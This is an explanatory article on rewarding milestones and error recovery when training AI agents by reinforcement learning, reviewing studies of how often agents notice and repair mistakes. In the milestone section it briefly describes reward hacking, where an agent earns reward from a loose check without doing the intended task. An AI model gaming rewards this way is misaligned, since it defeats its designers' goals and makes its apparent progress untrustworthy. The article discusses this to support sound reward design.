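# Rewarding milestones and error recovery when training AI agents

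## What does it mean to reward progress and recovery rather than only completion?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, calling software tools or clicking through web pages, and reading each result before choosing the next action. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the actions in the better attempts more likely. In the simplest setup, the score depends only on whether the agent finished the task. This score carries little information on a long task, because an agent that completed most of the steps and one that went wrong at the start both receive zero. Researchers have tried to add information by giving partial credit for intermediate milestones and by using training signals aimed at noticing and repairing mistakes.

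### One task and one mistake

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to export last quarter's orders, remove the refunds, total the rest by region and email the sheet. The order database, spreadsheet program and mail server make up the agent's *environment*. The agent issues an action, such as a database query, and the environment returns an observation, such as a table. The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each next action. A *rollout*, or trajectory, is the record of one attempt from start to end. Rollouts can be long. In *When Every Rollout Fails*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report an average of 83.7 turns for a 9-billion-parameter model repairing software.

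In this rollout the agent filters for the right quarter of the wrong year, but nothing crashes and the query returns a plausible table. The agent is now in an *error state*, which means the environment and the history both contain an unrepaired mistake. *Recovery* means getting from there to a state from which the agent does complete the task. If the agent spots the wrong dates in the table and reruns the query, it has also shown *self-correction*, which means finding and fixing its own mistake. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls self-correction "intrinsic" when it uses only the model's own signal, with no outside check such as a complaint from the manager.

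An agent can recover from an error without undoing it, although *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's desktop, defines recovery more narrowly as restoring a past state. The agent in the example can leave the wrong table where it is and export a second one. Once it has emailed the wrong totals, it has no past state to restore, and the best it can do is send a correction.

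A *verifier* is a program or judge that checks whether the agent did the task. Here it might open the sent email and compare the attached totals with the true ones. An *outcome reward* is a single reward given at the end, 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it didn't. A *process reward* is any reward for steps along the way, and a *milestone reward* is a process reward for reaching a specified intermediate state. The example has four milestones: the right orders exported, the refunds removed from them, correct regional totals, and the correct sheet in the manager's inbox. Each milestone depends on the right data, so a rollout that stays in the wrong year reaches none of them. A looser check, which tested only whether some table without refunds existed, would reward work on the wrong year. The agent could then *game* the reward, also called reward hacking, by earning it without doing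 what its designers wanted.

### From eight attempts to a training signal

Many of the experiments on agents use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. If rollout $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its *group-relative advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

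where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the number is entirely about how an attempt compares with its peers.

If one rollout in a group of eight, the size Hou and colleagues use, delivers the right sheet and the other seven fail, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.125 \times 0.875} \approx 0.331$. The success gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 \approx +2.65$, and each failure gets $-0.125/0.331 \approx -0.38$. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by seven instead of eight, gives +2.47 and −0.35.) The success's advantage is therefore equal in size to those of the seven failures combined.

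Every action in a rollout receives the same number. If the successful agent first chose the wrong year and then fixed it, the update makes both the wrong date filter and the repair more likely. If another agent exported the right orders, removed the refunds and totalled the orders correctly, but then mistyped the manager's address, its correct steps also get −0.38. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) describes this penalty on locally correct steps as a basic weakness of outcome-based training. Working out which actions in a long rollout deserve credit or blame is called *credit assignment*. Some of the noise cancels over many groups, since a wrong date filter should turn up more often in failures than in successes, but that takes many rollouts.

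If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean of zero, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the reward. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A group in which every rollout succeeds gives no signal either, but in that case the policy can already do the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a short proof that if a policy succeeds with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. With groups of eight, that is 66% of groups when $p$ is 5% and 92% when $p$ is 1%.

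This is common. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Learning from Viable Failure Prefixes*, found that over 90% of the steps GRPO collected early in training on WebShop, a simulated online store, had zero advantage. They also give an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, in which three rollouts fail to put a cooled mug on the countertop. GRPO treats all three alike, even though in one the agent finds the mug and heads for the fridge, while in the others it picks up the wrong object or searches irrelevant places.

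Milestone credit distinguishes between such failures by scoring each attempt on the share of milestones it reached. Of the eight failed attempts at the sales report, which has four milestones, four might never leave the wrong year and score 0. Three might export the right orders but leave the refunds in, scoring ¼ each, and one might get the totals right but send them to the wrong address, scoring ¾. The mean is now 0.1875 and the standard deviation about 0.242, so the advantages are −0.77, +0.26 and +2.32, and the policy can learn from these attempts again.

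The calculation reinforces the best failed rollout nearly as strongly as it reinforced the successful one earlier, because it only compares each rollout with the rest of its group. The +2.32 also applies equally to the step that mistyped the address and the steps that got the totals right. Partial credit spread over a whole rollout supplies the missing signal but doesn't solve credit assignment, which requires attaching credit to particular steps.

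### Why repair matters more on longer tasks

Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step ruins the task. The chance that 100 steps all go right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the agent can repair half of its errors without taking extra steps, only 0.5% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to $0.995^{100}$, or about 61%. If it can repair nine errors in ten, the chance is about 90%.

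*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the number of steps at which success falls to a given level $s$ as $\ln(s)/\ln(p)$, where $p$ is the accuracy per step. For even odds of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 138 at 99.5%. By this formula, repairing half of the errors doubles the length of task the agent can handle, just as making half as many would.

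All of this assumes that each step has the same chance of going wrong whatever came before, and that each error has the same chance of being repaired. There is good reason to doubt that. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a simple running sum and planted wrong answers in the chat history. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Where one mistake makes others more likely, an early repair is worth more than the calculation above suggests.

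Measured success rates deviate from the formula in both directions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. If failures were independent, it would have completed $0.758^4$, or 33%, of tasks about four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. The average over all ten models in the study fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, which is above the 34% that the same calculation predicts. Researchers also disagree about whether an agent's risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up an earlier hypothesis that the risk stays constant. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that plots of success against task length cannot show that the risk changes, because a mixture of harder and easier tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve. The 37% and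 61% are best read as an illustration of how much repair could help, not as a forecast for any agent.

The other simplification is that an unrepaired error ruins the task at once. In the sales example, the wrong table does no harm until the email goes out, so the agent can catch it at any step before then. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models this by treating a run as clean, contaminated or irreversibly failed. It assumes a 3% chance per step of an error, and a 5% chance per step that a contaminated run fails for good. With no chance of repair, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing irreversibly. With a 25% chance of repair per step, about 60% do. The parameters are invented, but the structure seems closer to how real tasks go wrong.

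An experiment by He, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *PIVOTOPD*, suggests that this window for repair exists in practice, at least in ALFWorld. They replayed 72 failed rollouts of the model Qwen3-8B in which some action had moved the agent further from its goal. Without intervention, 8% of the replays succeeded, compared with 59% when the first such mistake was corrected. When the researchers left the mistake in place but forced the best action for the next two turns, 58% succeeded, so recovering from the mistake helped almost as much as avoiding it. However, the forced actions came from an oracle that sees the full state of the simulated house, which ordinary agents cannot, and household chores in a text game are easier to undo than sending an email. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues more broadly that long tasks fail mainly because agents rarely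 catch or reverse one early mistake, rather than because they make more mistakes.

### Milestone pay, correction bonuses and error-state starts

Methods for teaching progress or recovery can differ in what they change. Some change what earns a reward, either by rewarding milestones or by giving a bonus for correcting an error. Others start rollouts from error states, which changes where practice begins without changing the reward. The table shows what four rollouts of the sales task would earn under each scheme. Completion earns 1, and replacing the wrong year's table earns an invented bonus of ½ where the bonus applies.

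| Scheme | Right year at once, task done | Wrong year, repaired, task done | Wrong year, repaired, refunds left in | Wrong year throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of milestones | 1 | 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| Completion plus correction bonus | 1 | 1½ | ½ | 0 |
| Error-state start, completion only | does not arise | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, Zheng, Mo and colleagues (2026) reward milestones when training agents to operate phone apps. A failed rollout receives a reward equal to the share of milestones it reached, plus a little extra at the steps that reached them. The reward doesn't depend on how the agent reached a milestone. An agent that picks the right year at once and one that corrects a wrong choice receive the same quarter of the milestone reward, so any skill at recovery is a by-product.

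A correction bonus rewards the change from wrong to right. As the table shows, a crude bonus gives an agent that makes a mistake and fixes it more reward than an agent that makes no mistake. A method can reward revision without rewarding the change itself. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the model attempts a task, reads the feedback, writes a reflection on what to do differently, and tries again. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt. That reward would not depend on how badly the first attempt failed, whereas a bonus for improvement would depend on the difference between the two scores.

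*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from error states and rewards only completion. Its agents work at a command line. When a rollout fails, the method saves the history and the state of the machine, and later has the policy make 16 attempts from that point. The verifier checks only whether the agent completes the original task. In the sales example, eight rollouts would begin with the wrong year's table already in place. If three delivered the right sheet, those three would get +1.29 and the other five −0.77.

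Xie and colleagues score these attempts in separate groups from those that begin cleanly, so the algorithm never penalises a recovery for its worse start. They also favour recent failures as starting points, which keeps the practice close to *on-policy data*, meaning data that the current policy produced, including its own mistakes. The failed rollout gets no reward for supplying the starting point, so the scheme gives no extra reward for making mistakes. However, each attempt opens with a prompt to recover, so the agent practises repairing mistakes more than noticing them.

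Many training recipes also include imitation, which is not a reward. Xie and colleagues first train their model to copy a stronger model's successful repairs, then use reinforcement learning. The finished agent solves 34.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 20.2% for the model they began with. The 14.6-point gain is the combined result of both stages.

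## How often do agents notice and repair their own mistakes?

On short computer tasks, agents repair about half of their mistakes unaided, usually within a few steps. They do much worse on long tasks where mistakes leave no immediate sign. Part of the difference comes from how researchers choose the mistakes they study, since a test built from failed rollouts leaves out every mistake that the agent fixed in time.

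### Counting every error

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to count every error in 1,259 recorded rollouts from two sets of tasks, one in desktop software and one on websites. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers then checked every label. An error counted as repaired if a later step showed that the agent had undone it or found a valid way around it.

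The agents repaired 659 of 1,202 errors on the desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of 201 on the web tasks (32.8%). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, though the slowest took 78. The desktop rate ranged from 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 65.9% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both models are now old, and current ones may well repair more.

In 172 of the 725 repairs, the annotators found no point where the agent recognised the error. Duan and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that keeps switching between two product pages, learns nothing new, and then picks the right product without mentioning the repeated switching.

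### The errors that agents missed

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, studied the mistakes that agents leave unrepaired. They ran six agents on workflows that span several desktop and web applications, and collected 619 failed rollouts. In each one they located the *root cause*, the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have completed the task. For example, one agent needed a wage figure from the latest tax return on file but opened the 2023 return instead of the 2024 one, much like the agent in the sales example that exported the wrong year.

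The researchers then repaired any unrelated mistakes before the root cause in each rollout, so each history contained exactly one root cause. They replayed the rollout up to the root cause, or to 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after it, and had the same agent continue for up to 100 more steps. This gave them 2,250 error states across 100 tasks. The agent received its own history, including the last 20 screenshots, with no warning that anything was wrong.

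They used three measures:

- The *error awareness rate* is the share of attempts in which the agent's reasoning acknowledges a problem in the earlier work. It doesn't have to name the exact error. A language model judges this from the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover.
- The *rubric score* is partial credit, the weighted share of a task's yes-or-no requirements that the agent met.
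- *Pass@3* is the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts met every requirement.

The table gives each agent's lowest and highest results over the six takeover points. The clean-start column shows how often the agent solved ordinary tasks from the beginning, also in three attempts.

| Agent | Error states | Clean-start Pass@3 | Errors noticed | Rubric score | Pass@3 after takeover |
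|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 69 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 54.9–68.5% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 139 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 24.0–48.1% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 175 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 33.1–41.7% | 7.4–23.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 613 | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 16.1–27.1% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 571 | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 2.1–8.4% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 683 | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 3.4–6.0% | 0–0.9% |

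No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any takeover point, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks. Both of these highest figures come from few cases. GPT 5.5 supplied only 69 error states, spread over six takeover points, while the three weakest agents supplied 83% of the total. The automatic judge was also slightly stricter than human graders, passing 18.8% of the 80 tasks that both graded, compared with 25.0% for the humans.

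Most of these errors were hard to see. Of those that became explicit before the rollout ended, 78.1% did so three or more steps after the root cause, with a median of 17 steps. In 60% of cases, the first clear evidence came at the last step. Hu and colleagues also excluded any takeover point after the error had become explicit, so the agents had to find each error before the history made it plain. An agent that caught one ten steps later did not count as aware. The awareness rate measures early detection of hidden errors and is a poor guide to how often agents notice obvious ones.

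Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failures. OpenCUA-72B solved only 5.1% of the tasks and noticed up to 26.1% of its errors. These rates don't show that the weaker agent is better at spotting errors, because each agent was tested on a different set. A strong agent avoids or fixes the easy mistakes, so its failures consist largely of mistakes it is bad at noticing. The clean-start tasks were also shorter than the recovery workflows, which typically chained three of them together. Still, a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on recovery examples noticed 25.0% of Kimi-K3's errors right after the root cause, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3 itself.

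Hu and colleagues see the same problem on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark whose tasks typically take more than 300 tool calls, up from about 30 in the original OSWorld. The best agents there earn 77.7% of the partial credit but fully complete only 44.3% of tasks. The researchers attribute this gap to early wrong actions that get written into a file or database, where later steps build on them. They may be right, but the gap alone doesn't show it. An agent that met each of three unrelated requirements 77.7% of the time would meet all three in 47% of attempts, even if no error spread from one to another.

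### Noticing without repairing

Agents did only slightly better when they noticed an error. In the CUA-Recovery test, 15.6% of attempts in which the agent acknowledged a problem passed the task's final program check, compared with 12.2% of attempts in which it did not. (This check is evidently looser than the full list of requirements, because one agent passed it in over 30% of single attempts.) Agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or fixed only some of the consequences.

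*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* reports a similar pattern. In 61.5% of 1,122 rollouts that contained a mistake, the agent flagged the first mistake at some point in its reasoning, yet in 69.5% of the rollouts it never recovered and solved the task. Agents noticed their mistakes more often than in CUA-Recovery, probably because the judges considered the whole rollout instead of a few thoughts after a takeover.

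Awareness and completion can move in opposite directions. When the takeover came 25 steps after the root cause instead of 20, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, but its completion fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the consequences become easier to see as the error spreads, but that the agent has to work out the cause because the screenshot showing it has dropped out of the 20-screenshot history by 25 steps. This explanation is plausible, although the two takeover points involve different sets of errors and, for GPT 5.5, very few of them.

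### Was the task still recoverable?

An agent might fail to repair a mistake because the mistake had already ruined the task. To rule that out, researchers need to know how far the agent was from finishing, and in ALFWorld the oracle program can compute this. He and colleagues write $L(s_t)$ for the smallest number of actions that would complete the task from state $s_t$, or infinity if the task has become impossible. They define a *pivotal mistake* as an action after which

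$$L(s_{t+1}) > L(s_t).$$

If an agent six actions from its goal picks up the wrong object and now needs eight actions, it has made a pivotal mistake. An action that wastes a turn but leaves the agent six actions away doesn't count as pivotal.

Three Qwen3 models made 420 attempts and failed 262 of them. Of the failures, 155 (59%) contained a pivotal mistake. The first such mistake came at a median of turn 8 to 12 out of 30, depending on the model, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns on average without recovering. In the other 41% of failures, the agent never moved further from its goal.

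Most of these positions were still recoverable. In replays of Qwen3-8B's failures, two guided turns after the mistake raised success from 8% to nearly 60%, about as much as correcting the mistake itself. With 72 rollouts, the success rates for guidance and correction are each uncertain by about ten points either way, so the experiment cannot show whether prevention or repair works better.

Two further replays help to explain why the model didn't recover by itself. Forcing a correct action at a later turn led to success only 17% of the time, so the timing of the help mattered. Letting the model choose again at the pivotal turn led to success 7% of the time, no better than doing nothing. The model had typically given the wrong action a probability of 0.999, so it nearly always made the same choice again.

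### Does repairing errors lead to completed tasks?

Duan and colleagues examined how error repair related to task completion in 727 rollouts that contained at least one error. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the rollouts in which they repaired every error, 20.6% of those in which they repaired none, and 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some. Full repair was therefore associated with about three times the completion rate of no repair, while partial repair was not associated with a higher rate.

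But these figures show only a correlation, because nobody intervened in the rollouts. An easy task or a capable model makes both repair and completion more likely, even if neither causes the other. A rollout needs at least two errors to be partly repaired, so the partly repaired group leaves out rollouts with a single error, where the least went wrong. That could be why this group did no better than the group with no repairs.

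The two things being compared also overlap somewhat. If the sales agent emails the wrong totals, the unrepaired error and the failed task are almost the same event. But a fifth of the rollouts with no repairs succeeded, so some of the errors must have been harmless. The ALFWorld replays are better evidence that repair causes success, because they change a few actions and leave the rest of the situation the same. However, they cover only one simulated environment, and the help came from a program that knew the answer.

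It is also unclear whether agents learn from a repair. After fixing one error, agents fixed 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same rollout, but only 47.5% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easier to fix, so an agent that corrects two misplaced entries in a form may not have learned from the first.

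### A proposed law of recovery

All of these studies report several numbers at once. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a single one for agents whose tools fail, for example by returning errors or malformed data. Each step incurs a loss of 1 if it ends in an unresolved failure, plus a small charge for the text the model processed. The total loss $J$ adds these up, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. *Expected recovery regret* is the average loss of a policy $\pi$ minus that of the best possible policy $\pi^*$:

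$$\text{ERR}(\pi) = J(\pi) - J(\pi^*).$$

Zero is a perfect score. Since nobody knows the best possible policy, they predict regret from an efficiency score,

$$\text{ES} = \frac{\text{RR}}{1 + 0.5\,C},$$

where RR is the share of rollouts that succeed and $C$ is their cost on a scale from 0 to 1. The claimed law is that $\text{ERR} \approx (1 - \text{ES})/(1 - 0.9)$, or ten times the shortfall in efficiency. Their own recovery system succeeded in 94.7% of rollouts and had an efficiency score of 0.814, which gives a predicted regret of 1.86. The measured value was 1.87, and the predictions for four other systems were within 5% of the measurements.

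Vuddanti and Chittiprolu use the best system they tested as a stand-in for the best possible policy, so that system's regret should be exactly zero, but the lowest regret they report is 1.87. If the reported figures are losses without the reference system's loss subtracted, the other four regrets should each be 1.87 lower, and the law's predictions for them would be 30% to 115% too high.

The formula also adds little to what the success rate alone can predict. A straight line, $10.77 - 9.34 \times \text{RR}$, matches all five measured values to within 0.07, whereas the formula misses one by 0.29. The line has the advantage of two constants fitted to the data, while the formula has none. Still, five points that fall almost on a line in success rate are weak evidence for a formula that combines success and cost. The derivation also assumes that a policy's average loss is proportional to $1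 - \text{ES}$, which comes close to assuming the result.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may account for part of the close fit, and that computing the score still requires running the agent. For now, reporting success and cost separately seems more informative. The law also concerns faults in tools, which often come with an error message, so it provides little evidence about whether an agent would notice its own bad decisions.

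### Do mistakes lead to more mistakes?

In recorded rollouts, mistakes cluster. In the software tasks of *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. On computer-use tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Wang and colleagues cite similar results from other work. When GPT-4 edited code with a tool called SWE-agent, its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

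Mistakes can cluster even when one doesn't cause the next. Some stretches of a task are harder and produce several errors in a row. A single bad decision can also make many later steps wrong by definition, as when every calculation in the sales example uses the wrong year. The types of error fit this second explanation. Reasoning and planning errors make up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while wrong actions make up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes.

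Researchers can test whether earlier errors cause later ones by planting errors in some histories and not in others. Sinha and colleagues did this in their running-sum experiment and found that planted errors made models without a reasoning step less accurate. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after 100 turns when the history was correct, lost accuracy as the share of planted errors rose. Prompting models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

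In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) placed wrong answers in conversations with stronger models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), either as the user's suggestion or as the model's own earlier reply. Performance fell by 38% on spatial reasoning problems and by 40% on coding problems, partly because the models repeated the wrong answer. Performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

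Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning models were immune. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a reasoning model, so its result complicates that finding, although Nam and colleagues capped its reasoning at 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The tasks may explain some of the difference. The immune models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned. An agent repairing software can't avoid the effect this way, because it has to check its history to know what it has already changed.

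### Planted errors and an agent's own

Planted errors give researchers control, but they differ from the errors agents make on their own. Hu and colleagues sampled 100 rollouts from GUI-Reflection, a phone-agent training set built by inserting errors into successful rollouts. They classed 71.2% of the root causes as execution errors, such as clicking the wrong button, and every error was visible at the step where it happened. Among the agents' own failures in CUA-Recovery, execution errors made up 19.1% of root causes, planning and perception errors made up 57.3%, and most of the rest came from stopping too early or running out of steps.

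Models can repair some planted errors without special training. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers altered steps in models' written solutions to maths problems and let the models continue. Every model corrected some of the changes. Success fell by an average of 78.1% for models below 30 billion parameters and 41.7% for larger ones, while that of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not drop meaningfully.

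That ability may not extend to a model's own mistakes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach it by inserting errors into reasoning and training models to correct them. The models learned to correct the inserted errors reliably but not their own, even though the inserted errors covered the same overall range. A likely reason is that the model often would not have written the inserted error, so it looks out of place. The model's own mistake is a step to which it had already given a high probability, as with the wrong actions that Qwen3-8B rated at 0.999. A high score on inserted errors may therefore overstate how well an agent would catch its own.

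## Does rewarding only completion already teach recovery?

Rewarding only completion does teach agents some recovery. Agents trained this way choose better actions after something has gone wrong, but their choices in ordinary situations stay about the same or get slightly worse. The training mostly reinforces repairs the model could already make, so it does little for mistakes the model almost never corrects.

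### Comparing actions from the same state

A trained agent's higher success rate doesn't show whether it makes fewer mistakes or repairs more of them. To find out, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared a model before and after training in identical situations. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, rewarding it only for completing the task. They then cut off recorded rollouts partway, half from the original model and half from the trained one, and had each model propose 16 next actions from every cut-off point.

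This comparison needs a reliable score for a single action, which few tasks offer. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid of ice while avoiding holes, and a program can calculate the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests it fails and revises it. Each submission's score is the share of tests it passes.

Zhu and colleagues created error states by injecting a wrong action. In FrozenLake, they made a random move and kept the result if it left the agent further from the goal. Such moves are much like the pivotal mistakes in the ALFWorld replays. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model altered the program, and they kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests.

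| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the trained model acted better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Error states where the trained model acted better | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success from an error state, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success from an error state, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The two success rates are weaker evidence of recovery than they look, because the trained model also completes more tasks from a clean start. Given eight attempts and the full number of turns, it solved 72.4% of FrozenLake tasks, compared with 61.6% for the original model, and 59.0% of DeepCoder-MT tasks, compared with 48.3%. Those gaps of about 11 points are not much smaller than the 13- and 16-point gaps from error states, though the measures differ. The comparison of single actions is stronger evidence. The trained model was clearly better than the original after an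 error but no better in ordinary states, and a general improvement would not explain that difference.

Injected errors can be easier to correct than a model's own, and Zhu and colleagues describe their error states as proxies. They also ran a small test on real mistakes, using 191 partial rollouts from BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. Each rollout contained a faulty tool call, and about half came from each model. Both models then took one more action from each rollout. The trained model corrected 79 of the errors (41.4%), and the original corrected 52 (27.2%).

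In all these tests the agent could see some evidence that something had gone wrong, such as a failed call, a failed test or its position on the grid. The results therefore show that agents got better at repairing fairly visible errors, but not whether a completion reward helps with hidden ones, like the wrong tax return in CUA-Recovery.

### The cost of relying on repair

Zhu and colleagues found that during training on DeepCoder-MT, the average reward for whole rollouts rose by 0.331, but the average score of a single submission fell by 0.097. They measured single submissions from 512 fixed states, all taken from the original model's rollouts, so these states may have become less typical of what the trained model encounters.

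A short formula from Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Confident First, Reflective Second*, helps to explain why repair can weaken the pressure to be right the first time. They study models that answer a question about a video, look at the footage again, and then keep or change the answer. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $\rho$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $\delta$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The expected share of right final answers is

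$$(1-\delta)\,a + \rho\,(1-a) = \rho + (1-\rho-\delta)\,a.$$

Each additional percentage point of first-answer accuracy therefore adds only $1-\rho-\delta$ points to final accuracy. Suppose the sales agent corrects 80% of its wrong date filters before sending the email and never changes a correct one to a wrong one. If its first filter had the right year ten percentage points more often, completion would rise by only two points.

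The formula explains why first attempts might stop improving, but not why they would get worse. Another cause, according to Lin and colleagues, is that the same parameters produce the first answer and the revision, so an update that improves one can disturb the other. The changes in their experiment on the benchmark Video-MME were small. Revision lowered accuracy by 0.3 points before outcome training and raised it by 0.5 points afterward, while first-answer accuracy went from 60.4% to 60.3%. Across three benchmarks, a method that rewarded the first answer for its own correctness and protected it from conflicting updates raised first-answer accuracy by 4.1 points over outcome training, and final accuracy by 3.7 points.

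An agent that relies on repair needs turns in which to do it. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B solved a task in at least one of eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them. (BudgetMix is a variant of the training that the next part explains.)

| Task | Turn limit | Original model | Standard training | BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 25% | 30.3% | 28.7% | 37.6% |
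| FrozenLake | Full (70 turns) | 61.6% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 25% | 34.0% | 29.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepCoder-MT | Full (10 turns) | 48.3% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| BFCL | 25% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 8.5% |
| BFCL | Full (24 turns) | 26.4% | 30.2% | 30.8% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 25% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | Full (10 turns) | 33.5% | 46.0% | 47.5% |

With a quarter of the turns, standard training brought no gain on any task. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but an agent can in principle solve any DeepCoder-MT task with its first program. On DeepCoder-MT, the trained models did worse than the originals, and the drop was larger for Qwen3-8B, from 42.8% to 31.5%. Later repair can't make up for a poor first action when the turn limit is short, or when the action can't be undone, such as emailing the wrong totals.

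### Step-by-step signals and mixed turn limits

Accurate process signals reduced the problem in FrozenLake. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded each move by its exact value, the trained agent performed well across turn limits, including tight ones. GiGPO, a credit-assignment method that compares actions different rollouts took from the same state, also helped. With a quarter of the turns, Qwen3-4B solved 38.4% of tasks after GiGPO training, compared with 28.7% after GRPO. Qwen3-8B gained less, solving 34.6% compared with 31.9%.

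Rollouts often pass through the same squares of a small grid but rarely produce the same half-finished program. On DeepCoder-MT, GiGPO left Qwen3-4B at 28.8% with a quarter of the turns, about the same as GRPO and still below the original model. Zhu and colleagues also had a language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rate each action from 0 to 10. Its ratings were not consistently good enough to help, particularly on BFCL, where no program can calculate the right score.

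BudgetMix keeps the reward the same and varies the turn limit. For each task, it draws a limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full number of turns, and the prompt states the limit and the number of turns remaining. A rollout that runs out of turns earns zero. An agent writing programs might get two turns for one task, leaving only one to fix a bad first attempt, and nine for the next, leaving more room to recover.

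Across four tasks, two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat standard training by an average of 7.5 points with a quarter of the turns, 5.3 with half and 4.0 with three quarters. It was still about 1.3 points ahead with all the turns, so the agents had probably not lost their ability to recover. The quality of single actions stayed level or rose slightly during training.

The comparison somewhat favours BudgetMix, because its agents had practised with short limits while the standard agents had trained only with the full one. The standard agents may have done worse partly because they were unfamiliar with short limits. If so, the results are weaker evidence that their judgement had declined.

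### Do reasoning models correct errors or confirm first answers?

An agent receives new information after each action, but a reasoning model working through a maths problem has only its own writing to check, so any self-correction is intrinsic. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that this self-correction emerges from an outcome reward. It trained R1-Zero with equally weighted rewards for a correct final answer and for following a format, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. During training, the model began to interrupt its solutions with "wait" and re-examine earlier steps, which DeepSeek-AI called an "aha moment".

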